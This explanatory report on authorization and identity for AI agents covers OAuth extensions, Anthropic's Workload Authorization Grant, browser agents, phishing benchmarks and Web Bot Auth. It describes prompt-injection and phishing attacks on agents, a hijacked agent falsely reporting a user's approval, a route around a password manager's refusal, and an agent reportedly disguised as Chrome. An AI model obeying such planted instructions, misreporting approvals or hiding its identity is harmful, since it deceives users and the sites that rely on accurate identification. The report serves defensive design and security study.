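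George Fletcher told the OAuth group in June that agents need "a more capable delegation mechanism" than these two fields, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). One gap is that DPoP ties a token to the key of the software presenting it without identifying any key belonging to the user, as Chu (2026) points out in *OAuth Subject Key Binding*. If Ana signed her instructions, the accounting service would need another trustworthy way to learn which public key was hers.

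Token exchange is harder when the two companies each run their own authorization server. The draft recommends that the agent first exchange its current token at the employer's server for a signed grant, then present that grant to the accounting company's server to get an access token. Ana doesn't have to sign in again if the second server trusts the first. As with SPIFFE, somebody has to set up that trust beforehand.

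### After the claim arrives

The accounting service may consist of many small programs. One receives the claim, another looks for fraud, a third updates the accounts and a fourth pays. If they pass along the agent's access token, an attacker could steal it from any of them. For example, an attacker who found the token in the fraud checker's crash dump could try to file new claims.

Inside the company, the receiving program exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which records who made the request, where it came from, the amount and a unique transaction number. For the train claim, the other programs would receive a token specific to this €84 claim. An attacker who steals it can't use it as an access token or apply it to a claim for €900, provided that the programs compare the token's details with the work they are about to do. But if the doctored hotel receipt caused the agent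 itself to claim €900, the transaction token would protect that amount in the same way.

Sheffer found a weakness in how the draft handles requests that leave the company again. To call an outside service, a program can exchange a transaction token for a new access token. But transaction tokens have no standard scope field, so it isn't clear how the issuer keeps the new access token within the original permissions. Sheffer calls the arrangement circular and wants the draft to resolve the problem or at least list it as an open issue. Version 03 still allows the exchange.

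### Asking Ana for approval

Ana has allowed the agent to file claims of up to €200. When a hotel receipt for €450 arrives, the authorization server can refuse the request or ask her. For the second case the draft points to Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to file the €450 claim and identifies Ana as the person to ask.
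2. The server sends a notification to an app on her phone.
3. Ana approves or refuses there, and the agent never handles her sign-in details.
4. If she approves, the server issues an access token with the extra permission.

Many agents already ask for confirmation in their own chat window. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept this as authorization, because nothing outside the agent can verify it. A hijacked agent could report that Ana clicked "yes" when she never saw the question. Her answer authorizes the agent only after the authorization server has turned it into a grant.

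CIBA is an imperfect way to get this approval because it begins with a request from the client, and the need for approval may arise partway through a task, perhaps in a system several calls away. The draft says this may need more design work. At a WIMSE meeting in June, some participants thought the application itself might have to handle late approvals.

Sheffer's more basic objection is that sign-in prompts usually protect against an outside attacker, but here the main danger is the agent exceeding its permissions. The agent whose request needs checking also starts the approval. CIBA lets a client supply a short message for the user's screen, so a hijacked agent could mislead Ana there just as it could in her browser. The server can reduce this risk by showing Ana the amount and account from the permission it is about to grant and omitting the agent's description.

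### The dispute over workloads

In an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South argues that workload identity may not be enough for agents, because their behaviour also matters. Two identical copies of the expenses agent can share a name and still act differently once one of them has read a malicious receipt.

In June, Kasselman told the WIMSE group that "AI is software", so nobody is starting from scratch. The minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), also record his view that the group has to solve identity before it can reason about authorization. The draft accounts for an agent's behaviour in other layers. The agent's operational state can count as evidence when its certificate comes up for renewal, and a warning from the monitoring system can reduce its permissions at any time.

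This is a good answer if an identity is only meant to be a name to which others can attach permissions and a record of past actions. South's objection would rule out almost any credential, since none can guarantee what a model will do. But the answer depends on someone noticing bad behaviour in time. With renewal every 30 minutes, a hijacked agent could keep acting for nearly half an hour before the next check, while the attackers who exported Cloudflare's support cases needed less than four minutes to do it.

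Sheffer supports the draft but sees a different limit to the comparison with workloads. The comparison suits agents that a company builds and runs itself. If Ana's employer rents an agent from a vendor, the employer may be unable to inspect the agent, give it credentials or control when those credentials end. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Agents on people's laptops are another awkward case. For these, the WIMSE meeting discussed evidence from the software that companies use to manage employees' devices.

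Critics of the model's use of OAuth argue that agents differ from the clients OAuth was designed for. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth 2.0 and what agents do. According to a later version, OAuth mainly assumes that a user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start, while an agent may work through many steps on its own.

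IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), an internet draft from July, describes how an agent's token may outlast its task. Suppose Ana approves the filing of November's claims, then cancels the task because a colleague has already done it. The agent's token may keep working because OAuth has no object that links it to the task. The draft would add such an object, called a Mission, which records the goal and its limits. The authorization server would work out the necessary permissions from it. AIMS also uses "mission" for an agent's task, but leaves the translation into permissions out of scope.

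This criticism weakens the claim that existing standards suffice more than South's does, because it concerns something a service could in principle check but currently can't. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues allows for such criticism, since one of its stated purposes is to find gaps that need new standards.

### The working groups in autumn 2026

The larger question behind the autumn's discussions was how much of OAuth to keep. On 14 September the OAuth group considered the proposal by Richer and colleagues to sign HTTP messages as an alternative to DPoP. This would protect each request better, but services would have to support a second method because OAuth already has DPoP. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the meeting as part of a series on whether some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold.

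The main open question in WIMSE was how the group's own credentials relate to OAuth's. By the time Ana's claim reaches the accounting service, it may come with an access token, an identity token and two separate proofs. The agent is the subject of the identity token, and Ana is the subject of the access token. Sheffer had said in June that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", and asked when a service could do without one half of the list. He suggested using WIMSE credentials alone for calls within one organisation that involve no delegation, and adding OAuth when the service has to know on whose behalf the agent is calling. Version 03 of the draft does not make this distinction.

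Identifying agents came up again in November at IETF 127, a full meeting in San Francisco. Besides the OAuth and WIMSE groups, an exploratory session called AUDIT dealt with tracing delegation and agents' interactions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked afterwards why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. A stable name for Ana's agent helps an investigator, but if only Ana uses the agent, it also lets every service that sees the name track her. The draft recommends that operators put as little personal information in tokens as they can, but this doesn't remove the problem.

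By then there were two rival proposals, both called AAuth. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes between them. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. Dick Hardt, the editor of the original OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a different protocol, which has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Hardt had told the OAuth group in June that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents' needs, and that his protocol already had three deployments.

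At the same meeting, Kasselman left room for both approaches, saying that operators need something in the next year that works with the OAuth systems they already run, while replacing the infrastructure could take nearly a decade. The group also had trouble keeping up with the number of drafts. Fletcher had used Claude to search for drafts on agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months, which he said was more than he could process.

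## Anthropic's Workload Authorization Grant

The draft Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) is for agents that run on an outside platform and often work for a whole team, so no single person's sign-in suits them. Paul Carleton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first posted the draft on 3 August 2026, and Anthropic announced beta support for it in commercial products on 8 December.

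### Why hosted agents share keys

Claude Tag is one such product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), a company can add Claude to selected Slack channels, and anyone in a channel can give it tasks. Each channel has one Claude shared by everyone in it, so one person can pick up a conversation where another left off. If Claude signed in to the accounting service as Ana, it would be using her access to work for her colleagues.

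Suppose Ana's employer has agents in 40 channels, and they all use the same ten outside services. Giving each agent its own credential at each service would take 400 registrations. Carleton points out that the person who creates an agent usually isn't the one authorized to set up credentials, so an administrator would have to help every time. In practice nobody does this, and the agents share one credential. A shared key hides which agent is calling and, according to Anthropic's announcement, often gives agents more access than they need.

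WAG replaces the 400 registrations with ten, one for each service. The general method is older than WAG. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomak, 2026) describes an industry shift towards federation, in which a program presents a credential from the platform it runs on to get access to something else. Carleton complains that each provider defines its own fields and rules for federation, and that nobody has applied it between agent platforms and online business services.

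### The August and November versions

Carleton wrote the August version alone and described most of its sections as placeholders. Version 02, dated 2 November, has five authors: Carleton, Nick Steele of OpenAI, Aaron Parecki of Okta, Arndt Schwenkschuster of Defakto Security and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) credits the draft to engineers from these authors' five companies.

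The August version presents WAG as a way to apply the AIMS model to agent platforms. The November abstract describes a mechanism for any hosted workload, motivated mainly by AI agents. It calls the part of the platform that signs grants a Workload Identity Provider. The basic arrangement is the same in both.

Anthropic calls WAG an open standard, and anyone can implement it, but at the IETF it is still an individual draft. A note in Carleton's November version says the draft "does not describe a shipped or committed design" and that every part may change. Anthropic announced its beta five weeks later. Companies that adopt WAG now may have to revise their software if the design changes.

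### From a grant to an access token

WAG builds on RFC 7523, an OAuth standard for signed statements called assertions. Under RFC 7523, an agent can get an access token by presenting a signed assertion instead of the temporary code from Ana's approval, so nobody has to be at a browser.

Suppose Ana's employer now uses a hosted platform, and a colleague creates an agent in the finance team's travel-claims channel:

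1. Beforehand, an administrator at the employer adds the employer's issuer to the list of issuers that the accounting company's authorization server trusts for this customer. The issuer is the part of the platform that signs statements about the employer's agents.
2. Ana's colleague creates the agent, and the platform gives it a permanent identifier. Nobody contacts the accounting company.
3. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a grant that names it and expires within minutes.
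4. The agent sends the grant to the authorization server and specifies which service it wants to use.
5. The server finds the issuer on its list, obtains the issuer's public keys, and checks the signature and the fields. It then applies its own policy.
6. If the policy allows it, the server returns a short-lived access token for that service alone.
7. The agent calls the service with the token, just as it would under ordinary OAuth.

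Only the authorization server's token endpoint, which handles token requests, has to change. Carleton chose this design so that services already using OAuth could adopt WAG easily. The August version also forbids the server from issuing refresh tokens, so the agent must get a new grant when its access token expires. The platform therefore doesn't accumulate long-lived tokens like those the Drift attackers stole.

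### Inside a grant

The grant is a JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields. Based on the example in the August version, one for the travel-claims agent might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://employer.agents.platform.example",
  "sub": "wimse://employer.agents.platform.example/agent/4c81e09b",
  "aud": ["https://ledger.example", "https://ledger.example/token"],
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634300,
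  "jti": "e2b7c4d0-51fa-4a86-8d39-0c6f7be91a24",
  "name": "Travel Claims Agent",
  "namespace": "employer/finance",
  "groups": ["finance"],
  "roles": ["claims-reader"],
  "ctx": "channel:travel-claims"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Check it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The employer's issuer | Is this issuer on the list, and does one of its keys verify the signature? |
| `sub` | The agent's permanent identifier | Does its domain belong to this issuer's customer, and is there a rule for this exact agent? |
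| `aud` | The intended authorization server | Was this grant meant for another server? |
| `iat` | Time of issue, here 09:00 UTC on 7 December 2026 | Is the grant older than the server accepts? |
| `exp` | Time of expiry, here 09:05 | Has the grant expired? |
| `jti` | A unique number for this grant | Has someone already used it? The server needs a record of past numbers to tell |
| `name` | A label for people | None, because the label can change |
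| `namespace`, `groups`, `roles`, `ctx` | The agent's team, duties and channel | Which permissions do the service's rules give to such an agent? |

RFC 7523 requires only the issuer, subject, audience and expiry. IETF's *Workload Identity* (2024) describes these four as the minimum that all platforms' assertions share. Carleton also requires the time of issue and the unique number.

Renaming an agent doesn't change its identifier, and the platform must never give that identifier to another agent. Otherwise, if the finance team deleted its agent and marketing's new one got the same identifier, the new agent would inherit any permissions attached to that identifier. Allam and Arderne built a similar system at Trigger.dev, a platform for running agents and other long tasks, and recommend the same rule in *Some things to consider when building an OIDC issuer* (2026).

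WAG also forbids services from looking for meaning in the identifier. With SPIFFE, an administrator can give permissions to every name under `/agents/expenses/`. WAG puts information such as an agent's team in separate fields, so the agent can move to another team without changing its identity.

### Prior trust and permissions

The administrator gives the authorization server the issuer's web address but no key or password. The server fetches the public keys from a location the issuer publishes, and the platform can replace a key by updating what it publishes there.

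WAG requires each customer of the platform to have its own issuer. If all customers shared one, the accounting company would have to check another field to tell Ana's employer from other customers, and a server that skipped this check would let in agents from any customer. A proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only recommends that authorization servers rely on keys tied to a single customer. WAG also forbids servers from merging different issuers' keys, because one customer's key could then sign for another's agents.

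The platform describes the agent, and the service decides what such an agent may do. The role "claims-reader", for example, has no effect until an administrator links it to a permission at the accounting service. The August version leaves the details of this mapping unfinished. In the November abstract, the authorization server's own policy determines access and may use the platform's description as an input.

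The platform's settings still have a lot of influence. The server must not reject an agent just because the agent is new to it. If the rules let every agent in the "finance" group read all claims, anyone who can add an agent to that group on the platform can give it that access without separate approval from the accounting company. The employer therefore has to control who may create agents and assign them to groups at least as carefully as it once controlled API keys.

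### Cutting off one agent

If the travel-claims agent misbehaves, the employer can stop the platform from signing grants for it. The other 39 agents keep working because they don't share a key with it.

If grants last five minutes and access tokens last ten, the agent could keep its access for almost fifteen minutes after the cut-off. It could receive a grant just before the cut-off, exchange it almost five minutes later, and use the resulting token for another ten. The accounting company can act faster by blocking that combination of issuer and identifier and refusing the agent's existing tokens. But blocking one identifier won't stop an employee who can create a second agent with the same group and role.

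The August version lists monitoring as work still to do. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, documents a related scheme in which a service can receive a notice that an identity assertion has been revoked. A similar notice in WAG would let the employer's decision reach all ten services before the tokens expire.

### Stolen grants

A WAG is a bearer credential. In the simplest set-up, the authorization server doesn't authenticate the presenter, so an attacker who finds a grant in a log at 09:01 has four minutes to exchange it. A record of used grant numbers blocks the attacker if the agent has already used the grant. If the attacker uses it first, the agent's own request fails, which might draw attention to the theft.

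The August version lists two possible remedies without choosing one. The first, sender-constrained access tokens, would protect the token after the exchange, but a thief with an unused grant could ask the server to bind the new token to the thief's own key. In the second, the platform attests to a key that the agent holds, and the agent signs its token request with that key. This protects better against the theft of an unused grant, but it works only on platforms that give each agent a key.

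The platform also has to identify which agent is requesting a grant. At Trigger.dev, each attempt at a task gets its own signed run token, which it exchanges for a credential that outside services accept. Allam and Arderne's system rejects run tokens from finished attempts, but an attacker who copies one from a running attempt can still use it.

### The platform's signing key

An attacker who steals the issuer's private key can sign grants for any of the employer's agents, with any group or role, at every service that trusts the issuer. The attacker can also invent agents, because the services are supposed to accept identifiers they haven't seen before. Short expiry times don't prevent this, because the attacker can sign a new grant whenever one expires.

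Using one issuer per customer should confine the damage to one company, provided that each issuer has its own key. It helps less if the platform keeps all the keys in one system and the attacker takes it over. Allam and Arderne also use separate keys for run tokens and credentials sent to outside services, so that neither can be used in place of the other.

To recover, the platform removes the stolen key's public half from its published list and starts signing with a new key. A server that has saved the old list may accept forged grants until it fetches the updated list. Access tokens the attacker has already obtained work until they expire or the service revokes them.

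WAG leaves the platform with fewer secrets to protect than Drift, which held a large store of customers' tokens, but each secret is more powerful. This is probably a good tradeoff if the platform keeps its signing keys in hardware that never releases them, because an attacker would then have to stay inside the platform to forge grants.

### The platform's word

The service has to trust the platform even when nobody has stolen a key. In the basic design the agent doesn't sign anything, and Carleton leaves attestation of the running agent out of scope. If the platform's software confuses two agents, or a dishonest employee there requests a grant in an agent's name, the service still receives a valid signature. The service's log records the agent the platform named, which may not be the agent that acted.

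An employer can put its own identity provider, the system that manages its staff's sign-ins, between the platform and the services. With three agent platforms and ten services, direct trust takes 30 entries, while going through an identity provider takes 13, one for each platform and one for each service. The employer can also refuse an agent at the identity provider and keep its own record. But the identity provider still relies on the platform to identify the agent making the request.

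Published criticism mostly concerns the wider pattern. McGuinness, discussing a different scheme in which agent providers vouch for their users, argues that the OAuth community should make such connections easy with existing standards and not "fork the grant surface". WAG largely avoids this objection by reusing the RFC 7523 request format and adding rules about issuers and identifiers. Carleton and co-authors leave open whether WAG needs a separate document.

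### No person in the grant

WAG covers agents that act on their own behalf. If Ana asks the channel's agent for a list of unpaid claims, the grant identifies the agent and perhaps the channel, but not Ana. To find out who made the request, the accounting company would have to ask her employer or the platform.

The service also can't adjust its answer to Ana's own permissions, because a WAG grant doesn't name a user whose permissions it could check. If the agent may read everyone's claims, a trainee in the channel can ask it about the finance director's hotel bills. Block's system, by contrast, limits a tool to permissions that the user both has and has delegated. In Claude Tag, administrators choose which channels can reach a system, so adding someone to a channel may give them indirect access to the accounts.

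Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) specify a related grant that does carry a user's identity, and the OAuth working group has adopted their draft. Anthropic also has a product for individual users' access, which has been generally available since 24 August. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) describes how administrators can use it to connect staff to tools through their company's identity provider, without a separate OAuth approval from each person. The product also uses signed grants and a separate trusted issuer for each customer.

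For Ana's €84 train claim, the accounting service must check whom to reimburse and whether she requested the payment, so a grant with her identity fits better than WAG. WAG suits a weekly report on unpaid claims, which the agent prepares for the whole team. Carleton intends WAG to work with delegation tokens that name the user as subject and the agent as actor, but leaves the details to later documents.

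### Adoption by December 2026

Support for the Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) is new and mostly in testing. Several of the companies use WAG with MCP servers, which give agents access to tools and data.

| Company or product | Part it plays | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | Issues grants to agents in Slack channels | Public beta |
| Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for hosting customers' agents | Issues grants from a credential vault | Private beta |
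| Datadog and PostHog, which sell software for monitoring and product analysis | Accept grants at their MCP servers | Supported |
| Defakto | Acts as an identity provider between platforms and services | Supported |
| Okta | The same | In development |
| CVS Health, a US pharmacy and insurance company | Connects its agents to internal MCP servers | In use |

CVS Health runs its agents on Claude Managed Agents. Its teams can build new agents without asking an administrator to configure access for each one, and the company has made this arrangement part of its supported reference architecture, a standard design for its teams. Neither Anthropic nor Pogorelec reports the number of agents or any measure of whether security improved.

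Datadog's own agents run on Claude Managed Agents and use WAG to sign in to Datadog's MCP server, so the company is on both sides of the exchange. All the agent platforms that Pogorelec names as issuing grants belong to Anthropic. An OpenAI engineer co-wrote the draft, but a second company's platform would better test whether services can accept everyone's grants with the same code.

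## Browser agents on other people's websites

A Workload Authorization Grant works only at services that have agreed to accept one. Most websites have made no arrangements for agents, so an agent has to open a browser and use the site as a person would. Suppose Ana's expenses agent needs the invoice for her hotel stay, and the hotel's site, hotel.example, shows invoices only to signed-in guests.

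### What the hotel sees

Ana could give the agent her password, which it would type into a browser on her employer's server. She could instead use an agent built into her own browser, where she is already signed in. Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an agent of this kind called Assistant. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of how it works. Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The clicks happen in the user's own browser, with the user's session cookie.

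Either way, the agent impersonates Ana. If it cancels next week's booking by mistake, the hotel's log will show that Ana cancelled it. Her session also carries all her rights, so the hotel can't let the agent read invoices while stopping it from booking rooms with her saved card.

Ana can close an agent that runs in her own browser. If she shared her password, she has to change it and end any open sessions, because some sites keep them open after a password change. The hotel can suspend her account or block an IP address, but either may lock Ana out too. If hundreds of guests use the same faulty agent, the hotel can't block that agent specifically, because it has no identifier of its own.

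### Tests on false sites

An agent with a password can give it to the wrong site. Three research groups measured this in the second half of 2026, using invented personal data and test websites on their own machines. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added false sign-in prompts to ordinary pages. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) told agents to sign in at links that were sometimes unsafe. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported scam sites and gave agents tasks to do on them.

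| Test | Agents | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Four models, all using the same browser software | 1,175 tasks on 80 cloned pages | 93% clicked the false sign-in button, and 86% typed in private data |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Seven models | 256 phishing cases and 256 genuine ones | 19.9% to 76.7% gave away account data, depending on the model |
| Wu and colleagues | Six models | 363 scam sites and 53 genuine ones | 11% to 35% went through with the scam; on credential-phishing sites, 4% to 10% |

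Guo and colleagues used a model to write a pop-up for each page that made signing in look necessary. The attacker in their test didn't know what the user had asked the agent to do. Every page deceived every model at least once in nine attempts. However, the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were already old when tested.

In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 leaked least and Llama-3.1-8B most. The phishing cases used eight warning signs equally often, such as a misspelled domain or a numeric address. In two of the eight, the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted or had a certificate warning. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain, but in 90.6% of those with an unencrypted connection, which accounted for more than a third of its leaks. Someone on the network could read a password sent over an unencrypted connection,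 but sending it that way is a different mistake from trusting a false domain name.

Agents also leaked data when nobody had asked them to sign in. Ahmed and colleagues told the same models to sort an inbox that contained a phishing message. An agent that rarely signs in is harder to phish, but it is also much less useful. Opus 4.8 leaked data in only 1.8% of these cases but failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests.

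Wu and colleagues found that agents went along with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 220 of the 492 episodes where a scam succeeded, the agent had already mentioned a specific risk. For example, one agent questioned a deposit to a private landlord and then paid it. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request, which the researchers tried on three models, lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points and task completion on genuine sites by 3 points.

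It's hard to tell how much of the gap between 86% and 10% reflects better models. Wu and colleagues used newer models, but they also made sure a clear sign of fraud appeared on screen before the agents could act. Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents a link and told them to sign in there, and the agents tended to treat the link as approved. None of the three tests included the strongest models available by December.

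Test pages may also be easier for agents to use than live ones. *When Bots Take the Bait* (January 2026) tested its attacks on 26 real websites, where agents often failed because the pages were too complicated. It reports that the attacker succeeded in more than 70% of the runs that ended in either a successful attack or a refusal. More capable agents will fail by accident less often, which could help the attacker as well as the user.

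### Credentials tied to the site's name

All these rates depend on a model's judgement about which site it is on. With a passkey, the browser checks that the page's domain matches the one the passkey belongs to, so an agent that mistakes hotel-invoices.example for the hotel's site still can't use the hotel's passkey there. Browsers also refuse to use passkeys on unencrypted pages, the case in which Opus 4.8 did worst.

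Models can make the same comparison, but less reliably. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the official domain and told the agent to check it, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. It also completed more of the genuine tasks, so the drop wasn't simply due to greater caution.

A passkey protects only the sign-in credential, not other information an agent enters. The false hotel site can still ask for Ana's home address and card number. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, agents that had submitted a login went on to fill in a second page asking for identity and financial details. Many payment scams require no sign-in, so a passkey would not prevent them.

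A passkey also doesn't limit what the agent does on the real site. Suppose the agent signs in at hotel.example and reads a guest review with hidden instructions to replace Ana's booking with a non-refundable suite. The passkey worked as intended, since the site's name is correct and the sign-in is genuine, but the agent may still make the booking.

An agent can also carry data out of a site where Ana has signed in. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. But an agent with both sites open can read data on one and type it into the other. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing agent browsers often break the policy in this way, even without an attacker. They built a guard that enforces the policy in an open-source browser and report only a small loss of speed.

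### Filling in a password without showing it to the model

Many sites still require a password. A password manager can enter it for the agent:

1. The agent reaches the sign-in page and asks the manager to fill in the form.
2. The manager compares the page's domain with the one saved beside the password, and refuses if they differ.
3. If Ana has chosen to approve each sign-in, the manager asks her on her phone.
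4. The manager enters the password and submits the form. Meanwhile, the agent's software withholds screenshots and page contents from the model.
5. The model learns that the sign-in worked and continues from the next page.

A malicious email can't make the model repeat a password it never received, but the web page and any malicious code running there still receive the password. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which browsers filled in passwords without user action, put form data into hidden fields, or left passwords where scripts and browser extensions could read them. Hiding the screenshot isn't enough, because an agent that can run its own code on the page could also read the password field.

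The password manager also must not give the agent a way around its refusal to fill in a form. People often copy a password across by hand when their password manager won't fill it in. If the agent can do the same, a phishing site only has to convince the agent that the manager is broken.

Written instructions are a weaker substitute for this check. Ahmed and colleagues instructed inbox-monitoring agents to release account data only to trusted destinations. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna leaked less and completed more genuine tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell by 10.5 percentage points, but its completion rate on genuine tasks fell by 56.3 points. A password manager applies the rule in code, so the result doesn't vary with the model.

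A credential manager could also help the agent finish the job by opening the saved sign-in address itself, so the model wouldn't have to search for it. When a false message concerned a real bill or account problem, the agents in this study seldom found the real site and signed in there without leaking anything. The best, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 27.7% of cases. It did better when the account record held the full sign-in address (38.1%) than when it had to find the domain in an old email (17.3%).

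### Whether an agent can use a passkey

An agent can sign in with a passkey, although the protocol is designed for a person to unlock it. When the agent runs in the user's own browser, it clicks "Sign in" and the user, who must be present, approves with a fingerprint. If the browser runs on a distant server, the user's phone is out of Bluetooth range, and the user can't sign in with it unless the operator has built a way to pass the request to the phone.

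When an agent works unattended, software can hold the private key and sign for it, and the browser still checks the domain. But if a site requires user verification, it will refuse the sign-in unless the software falsely sets the "user verified" flag.

If the agent had its own passkey registered in Ana's account, she could delete it without affecting her own, and the hotel's records could show which passkey opened each session. But the agent would still have all of Ana's rights unless the hotel built its own system for giving some passkeys fewer rights, because WebAuthn has no standard way to do that.

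### How an agent signs its requests

The hotel can't reliably tell from any of these methods that it is dealing with an agent. Web browsers and bots send a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the software, but any program can copy another's. Sites also recognise bots by their internet addresses, but this is unreliable when many companies rent servers from the same cloud.

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature. It builds on RFC 9421, the standard for the signed HTTP messages that Kasselman and colleagues also use. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, designed it for agents and sites that have no earlier relationship, which is where SPIFFE and WAG are weakest. Suppose Ana's employer adopts it:

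1. The employer creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software selects the parts of the request to sign. These must include the hotel's domain and the location of the key directory.
3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag that states the signature's purpose. It signs all of this and sends the request.
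4. The hotel reads the directory's location from the request and fetches the public key over HTTPS, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. It verifies the signature and checks the times and the tag.
6. It decides how to treat the request under its own rules.

A signed request for Ana's invoice might look like this, with some values shortened and line breaks added:

```http
GET /invoices/4471 HTTP/1.1
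Host: hotel.example
Cookie: session=8f2c...
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.employer.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796634000;expires=1796634060
    ;keyid="q7Xk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:m3Jv...:
```

| Part | Content | What it lets the hotel check |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | hotel.example | The agent signed this for the hotel and not for another site |
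| `@method` and `@path` | GET and /invoices/4471 | Nobody has moved the signature to another page or action |
| `signature-agent` | The employer's key directory | The directory contains the key that made the signature |
| `created` and `expires` | 09:00 and 09:01 UTC on 7 December 2026 | The signature is still current |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key | Which key in the directory to use |
| `tag` | "web-bot-auth" | The signature was meant for this protocol |

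The hotel has to look up each key by its directory and identifier together. If it used the identifier alone, an attacker could publish a key in his own directory, let the hotel save it, and then sign requests that name the employer's directory. The hotel would find the saved key and attribute the attacker's requests to the employer.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Signing the method and path is optional. If the agent signs only the hotel's domain and the directory's location, anyone who sees one request can reuse its signature for any page or action on that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, so a stolen signature could work for up to a day. A site can require a single-use value to prevent replay. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent includes a hash of them.

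Patton (2025), a researcher at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague worried that the signature might not be secure enough. They proposed tying it to the TLS connection, although this kind of channel binding can fail behind a gateway.

The draft has no way to revoke a key. As with WAG, a site that has saved the old list of keys keeps accepting a stolen key until it fetches the new list, which could be up to a day later in the draft's example.

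### Status and use

Web Bot Auth was still a working-group draft at the IETF in September 2026, although the group intends it to become a standard. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, lists 30 April as the group's target for submitting its specifications for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it protects. Some software still sends an older form of the protocol's header, which sites may accept.

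A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of an agent, including its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The operator writes the description, so a valid signature doesn't prove that it is accurate.

### What the signature says about Ana

The hotel can now tell from each request that the cookie belongs to Ana's account and that the signature comes from a key her employer publishes. It can therefore distinguish the agent's downloads from Ana's own and block the agent without blocking her.

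The signature doesn't prove that Ana asked for the invoice or let the agent use her account. An agent with a stolen cookie could also sign its requests. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. It shows only that the sender had a key published at a certain address. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. Proving that Ana gave the instructions requires a separate record that she has signed.

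### Amazon v. Perplexity

Signing is voluntary, and an operator may not want a site to recognise its agent. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

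Amazon's main claim rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law against unauthorized access to computers. It argued that customers could not let an agent into the store against Amazon's wishes. It also complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' safety features, offers some independent support for the security concern. It found no third-party safety testing of Comet and noted that researchers had discovered several prompt injection flaws in it.

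Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

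A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access and that the customers' permission made no difference.

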